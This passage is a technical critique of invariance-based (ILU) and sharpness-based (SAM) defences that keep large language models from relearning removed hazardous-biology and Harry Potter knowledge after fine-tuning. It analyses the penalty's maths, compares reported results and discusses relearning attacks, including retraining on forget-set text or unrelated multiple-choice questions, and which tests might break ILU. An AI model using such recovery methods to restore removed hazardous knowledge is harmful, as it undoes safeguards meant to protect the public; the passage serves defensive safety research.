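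They measure a slope instead. If $w$ is the best classifier for an environment, the loss there has zero gradient with respect to $w$. This leaves a loophole, because training could shrink the features and enlarge the classifier by the same factor, which lowers the penalty without changing a single prediction. Fixing $w$ in advance closes it. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single number fixed at 1 is enough. The whole model then plays the part of $\Phi$, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier that leaves the output as it was. The practical version, IRMv1, is

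$$\min_\Phi\; \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \kappa\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w} R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\,\right],$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model has several outputs, $w$ multiplies all of them.

### A fine-tuning task as an environment

Wang and colleagues replace the ordinary loss in this formula with the unlearning objective $\ell_u$, which is the forget loss of NPO or RMU plus the weighted retain loss. Their environments are fine-tuning datasets $D_1, \dots, D_N$, each with its own training loss $\ell_i$:

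$$\min_\theta\; \ell_u(\theta) + \kappa\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell_i(w\circ\theta;\, D_i)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}.$$

A low penalty is meant to put the model close to a stationary point of the fine-tuning loss. Fine-tuning on that task should then change the weights little, and the forgotten knowledge should stay forgotten.

The replacement removes a safeguard, though. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a model whose outputs are all zero has zero penalty, and that only the ordinary loss on the same data rules this out. ILU includes no ordinary loss on GSM8K, so training can lower the penalty by making the model less sure about every word of a mathematics problem. The retain loss, which Wang and colleagues compute on Wikitext, indirectly discourages this. After fine-tuning, the ILU models solve about as many GSM8K problems as the other unlearned models, so any such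 damage must be easy to repair.

### What the penalty checks

A language model gives every possible next word a number, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the logit of word $k$ and the multiplier scales all of them, the probabilities are

$$p_k(w) = \frac{e^{w z_k}}{\sum_j e^{w z_j}}.$$

The training loss is $-\log p_y(w)$, where $y$ is the word that actually comes next. Its derivative at $w=1$ is

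$$\sum_k p_k z_k - z_y,$$

the average logit under the model's own probabilities minus the logit of the correct word.

Take a model that chooses between two answers and gives its favourite a logit of 2 and the other a logit of 0. Its confidence is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88.1 per cent. The derivative is $2\times0.881-2 = -0.24$ when the favourite is right and $2\times0.881 = 1.76$ when it is wrong. If the model is right a fraction $a$ of the time, the average is $2(0.881 - a)$, and the penalty before weighting is

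$$4\,(0.881-a)^2.$$

The penalty is zero when the model is right 88.1 per cent of the time, 0.32 when it is right 60 per cent of the time, and 0.02 when it is right 95 per cent of the time. On this reading of the formula, ILU compares the model's confidence with its accuracy. The multiplier works like a chatbot's temperature setting (it is one divided by the temperature), and the penalty is zero when no change of temperature would lower the average loss.

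That is a much weaker condition than having no slope in any of the weights. Suppose 88.1 per cent of the correct answers are "yes", and the model gives "yes" a logit of 2 and "no" a logit of 0 whatever the question. The penalty is zero. Now suppose some feature $x$ of the question gives the answer away, because it is $+1$ when the answer is "yes" and $-1$ when it is "no". The model has a weight $u$, currently at zero, that would add $ux$ to the logit for "yes". The gradient of the loss with respect to $u$ is

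$$0.881\times(0.881-1) \;-\; 0.119\times0.881 \approx -0.21.$$

Fine-tuning would therefore start to change $u$ straight away, although the penalty was zero.

A penalty on the slope in every weight would be $\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; D)\rVert^2$, which in this example includes $0.21^2$, or about 0.04, from $u$ alone. Wang and colleagues define ILU with the scalar multiplier, but their description of a model that stays stationary during fine-tuning fits the full gradient better. It is not established which of the two gradients their released code, Unlearn-ILU, computes, and anyone reproducing or explaining the results should check this first.

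The running times don't show which version was used. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unlearning took 15 minutes with NPO and 118 with NPO and ILU. Only the full gradient version would need second derivatives, because the scalar version's derivative has the simple form given above. However, the Zephyr-7B setup feeds 48 extra texts through the model at every step, and a similar batch on Llama would slow training under either version.

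### One dataset, three datasets or the forget set

Wang and colleagues compare three choices of data for the penalty. ILU(GSM8K) uses only the mathematics problems. ILU(Multi) uses GSM8K, AGNews and WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. ILU(WMDP) uses the forget set itself to imitate a relearning attack. They prefer a single unrelated dataset, which gave the most durable forgetting in their main comparison. It also requires the least of a developer, who can't know in advance what users will train the model on.

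The paper attributes the weaker result of ILU(WMDP) to a conflict between the two terms. The forget loss lowers the model's accuracy on the forget set, while the penalty pushes the model towards a stationary point of the training loss on the same texts, which may raise that accuracy.

With the scalar multiplier, this conflict depends on how the model forgets. A model that gives every next word the same probability has equal logits, so the derivative is zero and the two terms don't conflict. NPO goes further and makes the original text very unlikely, so the model is confidently wrong about it. In the example with logits of 2 and 0, a model that is always wrong has an unweighted penalty of about 3.1. A useful experiment would test whether ILU(WMDP) does better with a forget loss that stops once the model is uncertain.

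Wang and colleagues suggest that ILU(Multi) is harder to optimise because unlearning must avoid conflict with several fine-tuning tasks at once. At least two simpler explanations are possible. The formula adds up the penalties, so at the same $\kappa$, three datasets put roughly three times as much weight on the penalty as one. Wang and colleagues also split the batch, so each of the three datasets gets 16 texts instead of 48, which makes the estimates noisier.

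Noise matters here because the penalty squares an average. If the derivative for a single text has variance $s^2$, the square of the average over $b$ texts is too large by $s^2/b$. That is $s^2/48$ for one dataset. For three datasets with 16 texts each, and the same variance in each, it is

$$3\times\frac{s^2}{16} = 9\times\frac{s^2}{48}.$$

Nine times as much of the penalty would then come from noise. This might help explain why NPO with ILU(Multi) scores 51.7 per cent on MMLU before fine-tuning, against 55.5 per cent with GSM8K alone. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying the derivatives from two separate batches, whose errors cancel on average, but this step is easy to leave out when adapting the method.

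### One environment removes nothing

IRM finds stable features by comparing environments, but ILU(GSM8K) has only one. With a single environment, the constraint requires only that the classifier be the best one for that environment, and any model that minimises the ordinary loss there already satisfies it. If Arjovsky and colleagues had trained on only one set of coloured digits, the constraint would not have ruled out relying on colour.

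Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out how many environments IRM needs in a simple linear setting. Some features keep a fixed relation to the label, and $d_e$ others have a relation that varies. They show that with $E \le d_e$ environments, there is a solution that satisfies the constraint and still uses

$$d_e + 1 - E$$

independent combinations of the varying features. It also has a lower loss than the invariant predictor, so training will prefer it. With ten varying features, eleven environments remove them all, four leave seven, and one leaves all ten.

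Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for the linear case requires at least two sufficiently different environments, even under its most favourable conditions. In their experiments two environments were often enough, but neither the theorem nor the experiments support using only one.

Adding datasets wouldn't fully answer the objection either, because the environments in IRM are versions of the same problem, such as recognising cows in two countries. School mathematics, news topics and pronouns don't share a label whose causes a model could discover, and none of them has anything to do with virology. IRM is also designed for changes in the data after the model is finished, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself. Even a perfect IRM solution would therefore not guarantee anything about what happens to its weights later.

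### Errors that cancel

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRMv1's scalar penalty can be zero for a predictor that isn't invariant, even with unlimited data and any number of training environments.

In their example, the label and two clues each take the value $+1$ or $-1$. The stable clue matches the label 90 per cent of the time in every environment. The unstable clue matches it 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 75 per cent in the other. A sensible invariant predictor would use only the stable clue. But with the squared loss, a predictor that uses both clues can also satisfy the scalar condition. It outputs 0.956 when both clues are positive and 0.294 when only the stable one is, and reversing both clues reverses the sign of the output.

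In the 80 per cent environment, the ideal values are 0.946 when the clues agree and 0.385 when they disagree. The predictor's value is too high in the first case and too low in the second. The multiplier can only scale both values up or down together, and the two errors cancel exactly, so the derivative with respect to the multiplier is zero. The same happens in the 75 per cent environment, where the ideal values are 0.929 and 0.500.

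Kamath and colleagues then test three predictors in an environment where the unstable clue is right only 10 per cent of the time:

| Method | Loss in the first training environment | Loss in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Full two-level IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the scalar condition | 0.15 | 0.38 |

Here the scalar version of the penalty does worse than ordinary training. Adding training environments doesn't help as long as the unstable clue is right more than 72 per cent of the time in each. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits with the same proportions, the scalar penalty did about as well as ordinary training, which is better than the theory predicts.

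With more flexible models, the penalty can fail to detect a problem in another way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the varying features on inputs close to the training data and uses them everywhere else. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of varying features grows, so in practice it would look invariant. But it gets nearly every answer wrong in a sufficiently different environment where the misleading correlations are reversed. The theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, and ordinary training may never find it. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer from a low penalty on mathematics problems that the model is insensitive to anything else.

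There is also no principled way to choose the strength of the penalty, as Kamath and colleagues note about IRMv1. ILU seems to be sensitive to this choice. In Wang and colleagues' tests, $\kappa = 0.05$ gave too little protection against later fine-tuning, while values above 0.1 could weaken the forgetting. That range is narrow, and it is a bit odd that they report searching for the best value between 0.1 and 2.0.

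Given these objections, theorems about IRM give no reason to expect ILU's protection to carry over to new tasks. ILU could still work for reasons other than those that inspired it, and its reported scores are much better than those of plain RMU after fine-tuning on all six tasks.

### Smaller gradients instead of invariance

Wang and colleagues call ILU a form of gradient regularisation, a penalty that keeps gradients small, and suggest that it smooths the loss. This smoothing might fully explain ILU's effect, at least if the code penalises the full gradient.

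Consider one step of plain gradient descent on a fine-tuning dataset $D$, with learning rate $\eta$. It changes the forget loss by about

$$\Delta\ell_f \approx -\eta\,\nabla\ell_f(\theta)^\top\nabla\ell_D(\theta),$$

and the size of this change is at most

$$\eta\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\ell_D(\theta)\rVert.$$

The gradient penalty that Fan and colleagues tested as an alternative to SAM shrinks the forget gradient $\nabla\ell_f$, and a full-gradient version of ILU would shrink the fine-tuning gradient $\nabla\ell_D$. The most unlearning that a single fine-tuning step can undo is proportional to the product of the two gradients' norms, so halving either norm halves that maximum.

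This explanation has limits too. It covers only the first step, but benign fine-tuning continues until the model has learned the new task, and ILU models do learn new tasks, so their weights move. With Adam, shrinking the gradient doesn't shorten even the first step, so only the angle between the step and the forget gradient matters. A penalty on the product $\nabla\ell_f^\top\nabla\ell_D$ would target that angle directly, but ILU doesn't include one.

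If the code does use the scalar multiplier, the success is harder to explain. Matching the model's confidence to its accuracy on mathematics problems does not limit the length of $\nabla\ell_D$, and it has no obvious connection to biology questions. The penalty might instead change how the weights move during unlearning, in a way that nobody has yet described.

Two of Wang and colleagues' findings fit a general smoothing effect better than invariance. First, ILU(WMDP) also kept more of its forgetting than plain RMU did, even though its penalty uses the forget set, which is hardly an independent environment. Second, using three datasets worked no better than using one, whereas IRM depends entirely on comparing environments. If it used the full gradient, ILU(WMDP) would be very close to Fan and colleagues' gradient penalty. When the forget loss is the training loss with its sign flipped, the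 two gradients have the same length, and ILU differs only in squaring it.

As a simple control, a developer could compute the same penalty on Wikitext, which already serves as the retain set, or drop the penalty and add GSM8K to the retain set as ordinary training data. If either gave the same protection, it would be hard to argue that invariance to a new task mattered much. I suspect at least one would recover a good part of the benefit.

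### The angle between forgetting and fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues offer their own explanation, based on task vectors. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after some training and its weights before. Let $\theta_o$ be the original model, $\theta_u$ the unlearned one, $\theta_{ft}$ the original after fine-tuning, and $\theta_u^{ft}$ the unlearned model after fine-tuning. They compare three vectors:

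$$\tau_u = \theta_u - \theta_o, \qquad \tau_{ft} = \theta_{ft} - \theta_o, \qquad \tau_{u\to ft} = \theta_u^{ft} - \theta_u.$$

The three movements are those caused by unlearning, by fine-tuning the original model, and by fine-tuning the unlearned model. The cosine of the angle between two of them is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and $-1$ if they are opposite.

| Cosine between | NPO | NPO with ILU |
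|---|---|---|
| Unlearning and fine-tuning the original model | −0.92 | −0.64 |
| Fine-tuning after unlearning, and unlearning | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning after unlearning, and fine-tuning the original model | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The paper counts unlearning as resilient if later fine-tuning doesn't move the weights against the unlearning vector, so that the cosine in the middle row is at least zero. It counts unlearning as vulnerable if later fine-tuning moves them in a similar direction to ordinary fine-tuning, so that the cosine in the bottom row is positive.

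Wang and colleagues base their case on the middle row. Fine-tuning moves the NPO model partly backwards, at about 114 degrees to the unlearning vector, and the ILU model almost at right angles to it, at about 85 degrees. But the bottom row is evidence against ILU by the paper's own criterion. ILU's cosine there is 0.36, more than twice NPO's 0.16, and the ILU model's later movement is also closer in direction to ordinary fine-tuning than to its own unlearning vector.

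The second criterion was probably a mistake. Fine-tuning two models on the same task ought to change them in similar ways, so a positive cosine may only mean that the model is learning the task. If so, the figures favour ILU, because fine-tuning the ILU model involves more task learning and less reversal of the unlearning. But this interpretation was formed after seeing the figures, and the criterion as written would have favoured NPO.

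The top row is stranger, because two unrelated directions in a model of this size should be nearly at right angles. A cosine of $-0.92$ means that unlearning with NPO moves the weights almost exactly opposite to fine-tuning. If this is literally true, a developer could remove much of the hazardous biology by fine-tuning a model on an ordinary task and then moving the original weights the other way. The cosine is also hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of an unrelated dataset, which is one whose task vector has a cosine near zero with that of the forget set. The paper's example is GSM8K. Wang and colleagues don't say which fine-tuning task they used for the cosines. If it was close to the forget set, the opposition would be much less surprising.

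Cosines also leave out length, and length decides how much fine-tuning undoes. Measured along the unlearning vector, fine-tuning reverses a fraction

$$-\cos(\tau_{u\to ft},\, \tau_u)\;\frac{\lVert\tau_{u\to ft}\rVert}{\lVert\tau_u\rVert}$$

of the original movement. With NPO's cosine of $-0.41$, this is 41 per cent if the two movements are equally long and 4 per cent if the later one is a tenth as long. The paper reports no lengths. Even a fraction of zero wouldn't guarantee that the knowledge stays hidden, because a model can regain it by moving sideways to weights that differ from both the original and the unlearned ones.

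## Does the protection hold for fine-tuning tasks not used in training?

ILU can protect a model against fine-tuning on tasks that weren't used in its penalty, at least when the forgotten knowledge is hazardous biology. Wang and colleagues computed the penalty on GSM8K alone and fine-tuned the unlearned model on six tasks. The five new tasks restored no more of the biology knowledge than GSM8K did. The protection was much weaker when the model had to forget the Harry Potter books. The answers in all five new tasks are also no longer than a label, so it's unclear how well ILU would work under heavier training.

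### One familiar task and five new ones

The main experiment uses Zephyr-7B, unlearned on WMDP with RMU or NPO, with and without ILU. Each model then goes through six separate fine-tuning runs, one for each task. The tasks are GSM8K, AGNews, SST-2, WinoGrande, MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and QQP (judging whether two Quora questions mean the same thing).

The table gives robust accuracy, which is forget quality averaged over three points: a quarter of the way through fine-tuning, halfway, and the end.

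| Fine-tuning task | RMU | RMU with ILU | NPO | NPO with ILU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (used in the penalty) | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| AGNews | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| SST-2 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| WinoGrande | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| MNLI | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| QQP | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

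The original model, which never went through unlearning, serves as a control and stays at 0.36 or 0.37 on all six tasks. The fine-tuning therefore neither teaches biology nor spoils the original model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, so a fall in an unlearned model's forget quality means that knowledge is coming back.

RMU raises the forgetting score by 0.32 from the original model's 0.36. After fine-tuning, it keeps on average about a fifth of that gain (a score of 0.42), compared with about nine tenths when ILU is added (0.65). The paper's introduction reports the 0.23 difference between these scores as a 23 per cent improvement.

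ILU protects about as well against fine-tuning on the five new tasks as on GSM8K, the task used in training. With RMU, robust accuracy is 0.64 on GSM8K and averages 0.65 on the new tasks, and with NPO it is 0.57 on both. This is good for developers, who can't know in advance what users will train on. If the penalty worked by making the model insensitive to mathematics training in particular, ILU should do best on GSM8K, so the results fit better with a general smoothing of the loss.

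Only part of ILU's 0.09 advantage over plain NPO after fine-tuning comes from durability. Nearly half of it existed before any fine-tuning, when ILU raised forget quality from 0.52 to 0.56. The rest arises because plain NPO loses 0.05 on average during fine-tuning, while the ILU version loses nothing measurable.

ILU also changes which unlearning method works best after fine-tuning. Without ILU, the NPO model has forgotten much less than the RMU model before fine-tuning, but more afterwards. With ILU, the RMU model has forgotten more at both points. It also suffers little damage, at least on MMLU, where it scores 57.6 per cent against 58.2 for the original model. In Fan and colleagues' experiments with SAM, by contrast, the method that gained most from the defence was the one that badly damaged the model.

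### What the average can hide

The score averages results from three points in fine-tuning, so it makes methods that fail late look better than they are. A developer who releases a model cares about the result at the end of someone's fine-tuning run, which counts for only a third of the score.

The averages rule out a complete collapse by the end of fine-tuning on any of the six tasks, but they leave room for a substantial loss on SST-2. If the first two of the three scores were both 0.68, the level before fine-tuning, an average of 0.65 would put the last at 0.59. For SST-2, where the average is 0.62, the last score could be as low as 0.50, which would mean that fine-tuning had undone more than half of the forgetting.

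Wang and colleagues also plot forget quality after each fine-tuning pass, and describe only a slight drop for ILU by the time the model has learned the new task. RMU's forget quality drops early. If its final score is 0.36, its first two scores average about 0.45, so most of the forgetting had disappeared well before the end.

### The models did learn the new tasks

If fine-tuning hardly changes a model's weights, the forgetting survives, but the model also fails to learn the new task, such as sorting a firm's mail. Each model's accuracy on the new task is therefore as important as its forgetting.

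| Task | Original | RMU | RMU with ILU | NPO | NPO with ILU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.3 | 42.4 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 40.3 |
| AGNews | 93.2 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| SST-2 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| WinoGrande | 87.3 | 87.3 | 85.7 | 85.2 | 86.8 |
| MNLI | 85.3 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 82.4 |
| QQP | 92.8 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 89.7 | 91.2 |
| Average | 82.5 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 81.2 |

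The ILU models pass this check easily. Wang and colleagues also claim that ILU improves learning on the new tasks, and they attribute this to a smoother loss. The results support an improvement for NPO, where ILU raises accuracy or leaves it level on every task. For RMU, ILU raises accuracy on three tasks and lowers it on the other three, and the average is slightly lower, so it is fairer to say that ILU does no harm to learning.

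The learning rate for fine-tuning could still matter. It was tuned between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, and the paper doesn't state which value each run used. Two models can reach the same accuracy on film reviews with quite different learning rates, and the one with the lower rate will usually stay closer to its starting weights. Publishing how far each model's weights moved would show whether ILU makes forgetting more durable or whether fine-tuning just changed the ILU model less.

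The printed sample answers show what the durable forgetting looks like. After fine-tuning, the ILU models respond to a passage on the epidemiology of herpes with strings of symbols or with the same few words repeated, while the RMU and NPO models write fluent medical prose. They also respond with repeated fragments to the opening of a passage on the achievement of mRNA vaccines, which is newspaper knowledge. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model for its own use would run into this quickly. (The third example is probably a copying mistake, because the RMU and NPO answers to a passage about outbreaks repeat the herpes answers word for word.)

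### Swapping the training dataset

To check whether ILU's results depended on the choice of GSM8K, Wang and colleagues trained versions with AGNews or WinoGrande in the penalty instead, and fine-tuned each version on different datasets. Their heatmap shows forget quality at the end of fine-tuning, which avoids the problem with averaging. The rows are the training data and the columns are the fine-tuning data.

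They report that all three single-dataset versions outperformed plain RMU on tasks outside their own training, and that the same was true when they built ILU on NPO. Mathematics, news topics and pronouns have little in common as tasks, so the choice of dataset for the penalty seems not to matter much, as long as it is unrelated to the forget set. The version that used the forget set itself did worse.

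Training with three datasets together did no better than training with one. Across the six tasks, RMU averages 0.64 with ILU(Multi) and 0.65 with ILU trained on GSM8K alone, a difference too small to be meaningful on a test of this length. With NPO, the averages are 0.52 and 0.56, but ILU(Multi) also scored lower before fine-tuning, at 0.53 against 0.56, so both versions kept nearly all their forgetting.

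ILU(Multi) also provides a second test of whether protection is stronger on tasks used in training, because its penalty included three of the six fine-tuning tasks. With RMU, it scores 0.62 to 0.63 on those three and 0.64 to 0.66 on the three new tasks, so protection is, if anything, better on the new ones.

### News articles and Harry Potter

On MUSE, Wang and colleagues compare NPO with and without ILU, again using only GSM8K in the penalty. They use two different models here, Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on BBC articles and ICLM-7B fine-tuned on the Harry Potter books. Lower scores mean more forgetting.

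| Fine-tuning task | News, verbatim: NPO | News, verbatim: ILU | News, knowledge: NPO | News, knowledge: ILU | Books, knowledge: NPO | Books, knowledge: ILU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0 | 40.8 | 47.0 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 35.4 | 0.5 | 52.7 | 50.0 | 38.0 | 31.5 |
| AGNews | 14.0 | 0 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 14.4 |
| SST-2 | 3.6 | 0 | 44.1 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 23.6 |
| WinoGrande | 57.3 | 0 | 65.0 | 48.7 | 38.0 | 20.0 |
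| MNLI | 32.5 | 0 | 48.6 | 47.8 | 33.4 | 28.5 |
| QQP | 33.5 | 2.1 | 54.2 | 46.2 | 31.6 | 24.8 |
| Original model, no unlearning | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.9 | 63.9 | 59.4 | 59.4 |

ILU is very good at keeping the exact wording of the news articles hidden. The paper's text gives a verbatim memorisation score of zero after every task, but its table shows small nonzero scores after GSM8K and QQP. On the books, ILU's score stays at zero after all six tasks. Plain NPO also does fairly well on the books, where its score never rises above 9.7, compared with 99.8 originally.

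The two methods differ most sharply after fine-tuning on WinoGrande, where plain NPO's verbatim score returns almost to the original model's and ILU's stays at zero. But the ILU model also learned the task less well, reaching 59.0 per cent accuracy against 67.4 for NPO. Guessing between the task's two choices would get 50 per cent, so the ILU model gained only about half as much over guessing as the NPO model did. Its verbatim score may have stayed at zero partly because it learned less. The other five tasks are better evidence, because the two models reach similar accuracy on them.

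However, ILU removed little of the model's knowledge of the news articles in the first place. Unlearning lowered the score from 63.9 to 47.0, and it still averaged 47.0 after fine-tuning. The result is stable, but the model still knows most of the content. The unlearning also wasn't very selective, since the score on the retain set dropped by 13 points, nearly as much as the 17 points lost on the forget set.

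ILU does worst on the Harry Potter books. Before fine-tuning, the ILU and plain NPO models both score zero on questions about them. After fine-tuning, the ILU model averages 24, or 40 per cent of the original model's score, and the plain NPO model averages 35, or 59 per cent. Fine-tuning on GSM8K raises the ILU model's score the most, to 31.5, even though GSM8K is the one dataset that the penalty used. None of the six fine-tuning tasks contains the plot of the novels, so ILU had only hidden that knowledge, and not very deeply.

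Part of the recovery may have happened because fine-tuning made the model better at answering questions in general, including questions about Harry Potter. ILU had cut knowledge of the retained material from 66.9 to 45.2, a larger loss than with plain NPO, and fine-tuning brought it back to between 56 and 64. Even if so, the recovery is still a failure, because a user can get the plot from the model.

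### A comparison with two costlier defences

Wang and colleagues repeated the six-task experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with two other defences for comparison. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's activations during training, and tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR) simulate attacks on the weights. The original model has a forget quality of 0.28 and scores 62.4 per cent on MMLU.

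| Method | Before fine-tuning | Average robust accuracy | MMLU | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.61 | 56.8 | 15 |
| LAT | 0.72 | 0.64 | 57.8 | 21 |
| TAR | 0.72 | 0.70 | 58.6 | 7,442 |
| NPO with ILU | 0.73 | 0.70 | 57.7 | 118 |

Here NPO starts at the same level with and without ILU, so the whole 0.09 gain comes from better resistance to fine-tuning. This makes the test cleaner than the one on Zephyr. The gain is similar across all six tasks. NPO scores between 0.69 and 0.72 with ILU, and between 0.59 and 0.65 without it.

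TAR and ILU are indistinguishable on this measure, but TAR takes just over five days and ILU takes two hours, about 63 times less. Although ILU takes nearly eight times as long as plain NPO, two hours is short enough for most developers.

This comparison contains only benign fine-tuning, whereas TAR is meant for attackers who deliberately tamper with the weights. Wang and colleagues also don't report a relearning attack on the Llama models. ILU and TAR both withstand benign fine-tuning, but they may differ a good deal under attack, so these results don't show that ILU can replace TAR with a sixtieth of the computation.

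The Llama results list the original model's GSM8K accuracy after fine-tuning as 0.75, while the other entries are percentages. The 0.75 is almost certainly a fraction, meaning 75 per cent. The paper's average for the original model uses 0.75 and comes out at 75.0, below every unlearned model. Using 75 instead raises the average to 87.4, above every unlearned model. The unlearned models reach only 55 to 57 per cent on GSM8K, so if this reading is right, unlearning lowered their accuracy in mathematics by nearly 20 points, and fine-tuning did not restore it. The drop is about the same for all four methods, so it isn't specific to ILU.

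### SAM against unrelated data

The evidence for SAM on unrelated tasks is much more limited. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 60 examples from AGNews, GSM8K or SST-2 and concluded that smoothing consistently improves resistance.

Sixty examples are less than 1 per cent of a single pass through GSM8K, which has about 7,500 training problems. At the batch size that Wang and colleagues use for GSM8K, sixty examples produce only six weight updates. A full pass produces about 750, and their runs continue until accuracy levels off.

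A test with few fine-tuning examples can still be informative. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on just 10 unrelated examples restored most of the unlearned information, so a defence that holds for 60 examples does better than some unlearned models. But a firm adapting a model to its own work will use thousands of examples, and SAM's protection against forget-set text was already weakening between 20 and 60.

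ILU has been shown to survive full benign fine-tuning on WMDP, but neither paper tests SAM in the six full fine-tuning runs. Wang and colleagues had SAM models from a separate relearning test but left them out of the main comparison, where they would have been the most useful row in the table.

### Two papers, one attack, different answers

On that separate relearning test, the two papers report very different results for models trained with SAM, even though both unlearn Zephyr-7B on WMDP, attack it with one pass through 60 forget-set examples, and measure forget quality.

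| Method | After the attack, SAM paper | Before the attack, ILU paper | After the attack, ILU paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| NPO with ILU | not tested | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| RMU | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| RMU with SAM | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| RMU with ILU | not tested | 0.68 | 0.54 |

SAM barely helps RMU in Fan and colleagues' paper, but in Wang and colleagues' paper it lets the model keep 80 per cent of its forgetting. The gap between 0.40 and 0.60 is about ten times the test's sampling error. The papers share three authors, and the later one cites the earlier without mentioning the disagreement.

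Whether SAM or ILU resists relearning attacks better depends on which paper's SAM figures are used. In the ILU paper's figures, SAM beats ILU with both unlearning methods, but ILU would beat SAM with both if its results were compared with the SAM paper's figures instead.

Some of the difference in the NPO rows comes from how the two papers trained and selected their models. Fan and colleagues' NPO model started at 0.74 and had lost a great deal of general ability. Wang and colleagues tried a range of learning rates and retain weights and kept the model whose performance was closest to the original's. This favours gentler unlearning, and their model started at 0.52. They also trained for 2,000 steps, compared with 125. Because they accumulate gradients over four steps, this may be only 500 weight updates, but that is still four times as many. SAM may need more updates than Fan and colleagues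 gave it.

None of this explains the RMU result. In the ILU paper, RMU scores 0.68 without SAM and 0.66 with it before fine-tuning, so a weak start can't account for how little the SAM model lost afterwards. The result is also surprising because SAM can't protect the layers after the one where RMU measures activations. Measuring them at a later layer would let SAM protect more of the network, but the paper doesn't specify the layer.

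The second attack may have been weaker, and the unprotected models can't rule this out. Plain NPO ends at 0.37 and plain RMU at 0.36 in both papers, but these scores had already hit the floor, so a stronger attack couldn't have lowered them further. In Fan and colleagues' tests, attacks using 60 different passages and 20 passages repeated three times looked identical on plain NPO but left the SAM model's scores 0.14 apart.

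A milder attack could therefore explain a good part of the disagreement. To confirm this, we would need the learning rate and optimiser of both attacks, which neither paper gives. Wang and colleagues list learning rates only for the six benign tasks. They also don't give the perturbation radius of their SAM models or the layers they perturbed, and they don't say whether they repeated the attack with different random samples, as Fan and colleagues did five times.

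The ILU paper attributes SAM's better result in this test to prior knowledge of the attack. SAM uses such knowledge because it trains against changes that raise the forget loss, whereas the only fine-tuning task ILU trains on is mathematics. This explanation is partly right, but the advantage is hardly unfair, because the knowledge is the forget set, which every developer needs in order to unlearn.

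Running the same attack on both groups' models, at several learning rates and for long enough to break the protected ones too, would resolve most of this in an afternoon. Until someone does, it is safest to assume that SAM's benefit against relearning could be anywhere from slight to large, depending on settings that nobody has identified.

### How far "unseen" reaches

Wang and colleagues describe ILU as resilient even to unanticipated fine-tuning. The five new tasks differ from GSM8K in content but are quite similar to one another, since each asks the model to read a sentence or short text and pick one of two to four labels. The only one of the six tasks that requires a written answer of any length is GSM8K, which was used in the invariance penalty.

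The main results therefore include no case where ILU(GSM8K) was fine-tuned on a new task that required writing. GSM8K could be such a task for the versions trained on AGNews and WinoGrande, since mathematics would be new to them. The paper describes those versions as resilient to unseen tasks in general but does not mention GSM8K specifically. Writing may well have been the harder test on the Harry Potter books, where GSM8K restored more of the unlearned knowledge than any of the labelling tasks did.

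Real fine-tuning often involves much more training than this. A company that turns a raw model into an assistant trains it on a large collection of instructions with full written answers, covering every subject its users might ask about. It may then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Neither paper tests long instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, which would both move the weights further than learning to label film reviews and would probably both include some biology.

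Fine-tuning on subjects close to the forgotten material hasn't been tested. None of the six tasks is close to virology, and the relearning attack uses the forget set itself. Most people with a reason to fine-tune on scientific text would use something in between, such as lecture notes, patient records or abstracts from a neighbouring field. RMU with ILU keeps about 90 per cent of its forgetting on average through the unrelated tasks and 56 per cent after 60 forget-set examples. The second figure is probably the better guide for a medical company, which would fine-tune on far more than 60 examples.

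All the models have 7 or 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Larger models store more facts and learn new tasks from fewer examples, and it's hard to say whether that would make the protection hold better or worse.

Deeb and Roger recovered most of the unlearned knowledge by retraining on multiple-choice questions about other subjects, and the question format may explain much of that recovery. WMDP measures forgetting with four-option exam questions, but none of the six tasks uses that format. Fine-tuning an ILU model on a few hundred such questions about law and history, with no biology, would be easy and may be the test most likely to break ILU. If forget quality stayed near 0.65 afterward, the claim about unanticipated tasks would be much more convincing.

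## How the two methods fare in other groups' tests and against other approaches

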